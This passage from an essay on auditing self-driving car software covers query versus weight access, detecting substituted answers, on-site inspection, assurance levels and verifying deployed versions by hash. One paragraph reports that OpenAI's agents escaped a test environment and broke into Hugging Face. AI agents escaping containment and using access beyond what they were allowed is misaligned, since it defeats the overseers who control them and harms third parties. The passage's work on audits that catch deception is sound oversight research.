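*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the necessary minimum. It stresses that queries show what the system actually does and that the same tests work on any design. An auditor who studied only the weights could miss a fault in the software that connects the network to the brakes. This position is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since a minimum need not be sufficient.

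In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found that how much extra access helps depends on the task. They trained small networks to act as auditors and varied what those networks received. The number of queries mattered most for estimating the gap between two groups' average outcomes. Raising it from 4 to 100 reduced the error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the auditing network was large enough, while more access to the audited model reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

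The auditor's level of access mattered most for detecting dishonest answers. In this task, the developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different input. Given one honest and one substituted answer, an auditor who saw only the final decision told them apart about half the time, no better than guessing. More queries did not help. Adding the model's raw score and all its hidden layers raised the figure to roughly 69% on average.

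The classifiers in both tasks had only five inputs, so these numbers will not apply to a network that reads camera images. The first result also concerns an average gap, and a condition that occurs once in 100,000 encounters would hardly change that average. The result supports using queries to measure common differences, but not relying on them to find rare ones.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers often get only query access, while internal teams may see everything. Even query access is uncommon for a commercial driving policy, because an outsider can watch the car but cannot feed it edited camera images.

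### Secrecy, security and inspection on site

Manufacturers have good reasons to be cautious. A trained policy may be a company's most valuable trade secret, and fleet recordings show people who never agreed to be recorded. Someone who stole the weights could also use gradients to design a sign or sticker that makes the car drive incorrectly. Withholding the weights doesn't remove every risk. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary queries to copy models and extract training data.

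Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can inspect a model without taking it away. Auditors could prepare tests on a mock version of the model, and the developer could run them on its own servers and return only the results. For full access, auditors could work in a secure room at the company under a confidentiality agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites, and financial auditors handle secrets under similar rules. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, because rival companies regularly try to hire them.

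Auditors working on site can still miss a hidden criterion if the company sets the terms. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that they had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. An agreement to audit a driving policy should therefore let the auditor choose the scenes, run the model and publish the main result.

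*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the most capable AI systems. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the paper judges the top two levels not yet feasible. The proposal concerns AI companies rather than carmakers, but auditors of driving policies face the same difficulty in ruling out deception.

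### Matching the audited version to the car

Even an honest audit applies only to the software the auditor tested. Manufacturers can replace a car's whole driving policy overnight with an over-the-air update. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that they lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. Software can also change during an inquiry. In the Volkswagen case, Contag and colleagues found a December 2014 version with more elaborate test recognition, released after California had begun to investigate.

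To check that a car runs the software that was audited, the auditor can compute a cryptographic hash of the audited files, a short fingerprint that in practice changes if anyone alters even one weight. The car computes a fingerprint of the software it is running, and the two should match. Because a car could be programmed to repeat a stored value, the calculation has to take place in hardware the manufacturer cannot easily override. The fingerprint has to cover the settings as well as the network, because raising the confidence threshold alone can make a detector miss far more pedestrians.

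The auditor can then check cars chosen at random from the fleet. If 1% of the fleet runs a different version, a sample of 300 cars has a 95% chance of including at least one that does.

Existing rules provide part of this. Under UN Regulation 156, the manufacturer's record of each software update must include the update's purpose, the functions it may affect, and confirmation that the manufacturer has tested it, according to Zastrow's (2021) presentation for the carmaker Stellantis. Cars also carry a software identification number, but GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* describes it as an identifier that the manufacturer defines. The number labels a software version but doesn't prove which weights are in the car.

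Auditors also have to start counting failure-free runs again after every update. If a manufacturer releases a new policy every two weeks, each version needs 3,000 runs without a failure to keep the 0.1% limit, or 78,000 runs a year. That is feasible in simulation but not with actors at a kerb. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) describes repeated validation after each update as a recurring problem for certification.

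An easier first step is to run the old and new versions on the same scenes and look closely wherever their actions differ. The auditor should keep some scenes secret and replace them regularly, because a manufacturer could train each new version to pass a fixed set. Regulators have not yet decided how large a change should trigger a new assessment. A May 2026 document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lists "system updates and thresholds" among the topics that the UN's working group on automated driving still has to address.
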